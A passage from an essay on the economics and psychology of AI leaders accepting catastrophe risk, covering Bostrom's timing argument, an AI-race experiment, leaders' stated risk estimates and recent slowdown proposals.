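Both limits also compare launching superintelligence now with never launching it, but leaders can usually wait. If the risk of catastrophe is 20%, a year's delay helps someone with a 2.5% annual chance of dying from other causes only if it cuts the risk of catastrophe to below about 18%. A healthy 40-year-old might have a 0.2% chance of dying in the coming year, and would benefit if the delay cut the risk of catastrophe to just under 19.8%.

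The hope of a longer life gives most AI leaders little reason to hurry. Bostrom concludes that people who are old, sick or poor gain most from speed, while those who are secure and satisfied lose less by waiting. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to develop the technology quickly and then pause for months or a few years before deploying it fully.

The hope of a longer life could still lead someone to accept more risk. Jones considers a society with a risk aversion of two, in which AI raises economic growth from 2% to 10% a year. If AI only made people richer, the society should accept a one-time extinction risk of up to 4.9%. If AI also doubled life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, the limit would rise to 29%. Extra wealth becomes less valuable as people get richer, but extra years of life can directly offset a risk of losing years.

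Caring about one's own survival can make a person more willing to take risks. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* concludes that a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, but that selfish people who value their own survival should accept even more. Someone who expects to die of old age may want superintelligence within their lifetime, whereas people born a century from now don't need it to arrive this decade.

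Bostrom's calculation has angered some readers, and it leaves out future generations. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom calls the case for acceleration abhorrent in present circumstances. At 58, he worries about being killed by AI before he turns 65. In the forum discussion of *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, a reader objected that people also want their children to have happy lives and the world not to end. The reply was that people also love their parents, who have less time to wait.

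No one has shown that AI leaders take risks because they hope to live longer. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, summarized Bostrom's argument in the newsletter *Import AI 445* (Clark, 2026). At least one leader therefore knows the argument well, but that doesn't mean it influenced any decision.

### A race for two pounds

Researchers can test whether people take private risks to win a race, but not how they behave when their lives are at stake. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited people online and paired them as rival technology companies. 340 participants finished the experiment.

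In each round, both players chose safe or unsafe development. A safe choice moved a player forward one step, while an unsafe one moved them a step and a half and earned them slightly more. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player in front at the end won £2, or each player got £1 if they tied.

Unsafe choices exposed winners, but not losers, to the risk of a "setback", in which a winner lost everything they had earned in the race. The risk was the share of the winner's choices that were unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

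| Maximum risk | Share of choices that were unsafe |
|---|---|
| 10% | 64% |
| 60% | 56% |
| 90% | 56% |

Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, but found no difference. Participants' attitudes to risk, measured in a separate test, also didn't predict whether they chose unsafe development.

These participants were accepting less than a 90% chance of losing everything, because only someone who always chose unsafe development and then won would face that risk. A winner who made unsafe choices 56% of the time would face a risk of about 50%.

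Players in the experiment could also earn more by being slightly less careful than their rival. In a nine-round race against a rival who always played safe, one unsafe choice would turn a tie into a win, with a 10% risk of a setback, and raise a player's average earnings from £1.18 to about £1.99. Choosing unsafe development every time would cut average earnings to about 24p.

The odds that a participant would choose unsafe development were more than twice as high if the rival had just done so. Fernández Domingos and Han emphasize the fear of falling behind, but the evidence for it is weaker. The effect of a player's position depended on what both players had just done, and it was statistically significant only in some versions of the analysis. The researchers looked for these patterns after their original predictions had failed, so another experiment would need to confirm them.

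The most obvious difference between the experiment and real AI development is the stakes. People who would risk losing £2 to win a game might be much more careful with their lives. The setback in the experiment also affected only the winner. In a catastrophe that killed everyone, playing safe would not protect a company's leaders from a reckless rival, so they would have less to gain from being careful alone but more to gain from an agreement. The experiment didn't let players make agreements.

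### What the leaders say about the danger

Several leaders have said the danger is large. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, put the chance of human extinction within a year of roughly human-level AI at "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%". Dario Amodei estimated a 10% to 25% chance that something would go catastrophically wrong for civilization, a broader category than extinction. Sam Altman wrote in 2015, before co-founding OpenAI, that superhuman AI was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence.

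Other leaders have been much less worried, and some have changed their minds. Mark Zuckerberg said in 2016 that fears of an AI takeover were "more hysterical" than valid. Altman said in 2023 that he didn't think humanity would go extinct.

The simplest explanation for these leaders' behavior is that some of them think the risk is low. Suppose a leader puts the total risk at 0.1% and their own contribution at a fortieth of that. The added risk costs them only $355, so they wouldn't need to be unusually greedy or ambitious to go ahead. They would also think they were doing other people little harm, since they expect large benefits from AI.

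We have reason to doubt their judgment, however, because people who were convinced that AI would kill everyone mostly didn't start companies to build it. If many capable people honestly estimate the danger, those with the lowest estimates are the most likely to go ahead, so leaders as a group will tend to underestimate it. Yudkowsky and Soares make a version of this argument and add that optimism is common among founders. A financial stake could also encourage a leader to believe convenient arguments.

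Some leaders say the risk is high and continue anyway. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that many of them accept the arguments without really imagining their own deaths or those of their families. They also think AI researchers have grown used to risks that other engineers would never tolerate. Bridge engineers, for example, generally aim for less than a one-in-100,000 chance of serious structural failure over 50 years. Both explanations are guesses about what other people feel, though Yudkowsky and Soares have spoken to many of those people.

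A few people seem to mind the risk of dying less than the objection assumes. Musk has said that AI will most likely be good for humanity, but that even if it weren't, "I'd at least like to be alive to see it happen." The risk of dying along with everyone else does little to deter someone who means this.

Leaders' attitudes to a joint slowdown may be better evidence of what they believe about the danger than the estimates they give. In the example of the 40 people, a binding agreement would cost each of them $1 million but spare them a risk that costs them $2.84 million. A leader who thinks the danger is high should therefore want the agreement, even for selfish reasons, while one who thinks it is tiny would mainly see the cost.

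Altman and Greg Brockman seemed to want such an agreement in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, 2026. They proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities, and said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future. They also called it "imperative to continue building smarter AI". Their proposal fits the view that the danger is serious but no company can remove it alone. But it requires nothing of OpenAI until its rivals agree, and the limits could rise over time. EconoTimes' *Altman Says People Should Keep Control as AI Capabilities Advance* (2026) reports that the two men don't fully agree about the risks, so a joint statement may not reflect what either believes.

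Amodei announced a more costly step on the same day. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, reports that Anthropic postponed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. Amodei said the delay was mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), not to respond to a specific security incident.

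Anthropic did this without waiting for its rivals, although it had argued that slowing down would work only if the whole industry did it. The delay is therefore better evidence of concern than a proposal for joint limits would be. But six weeks is short, and better security also protects the company's most valuable property from theft.
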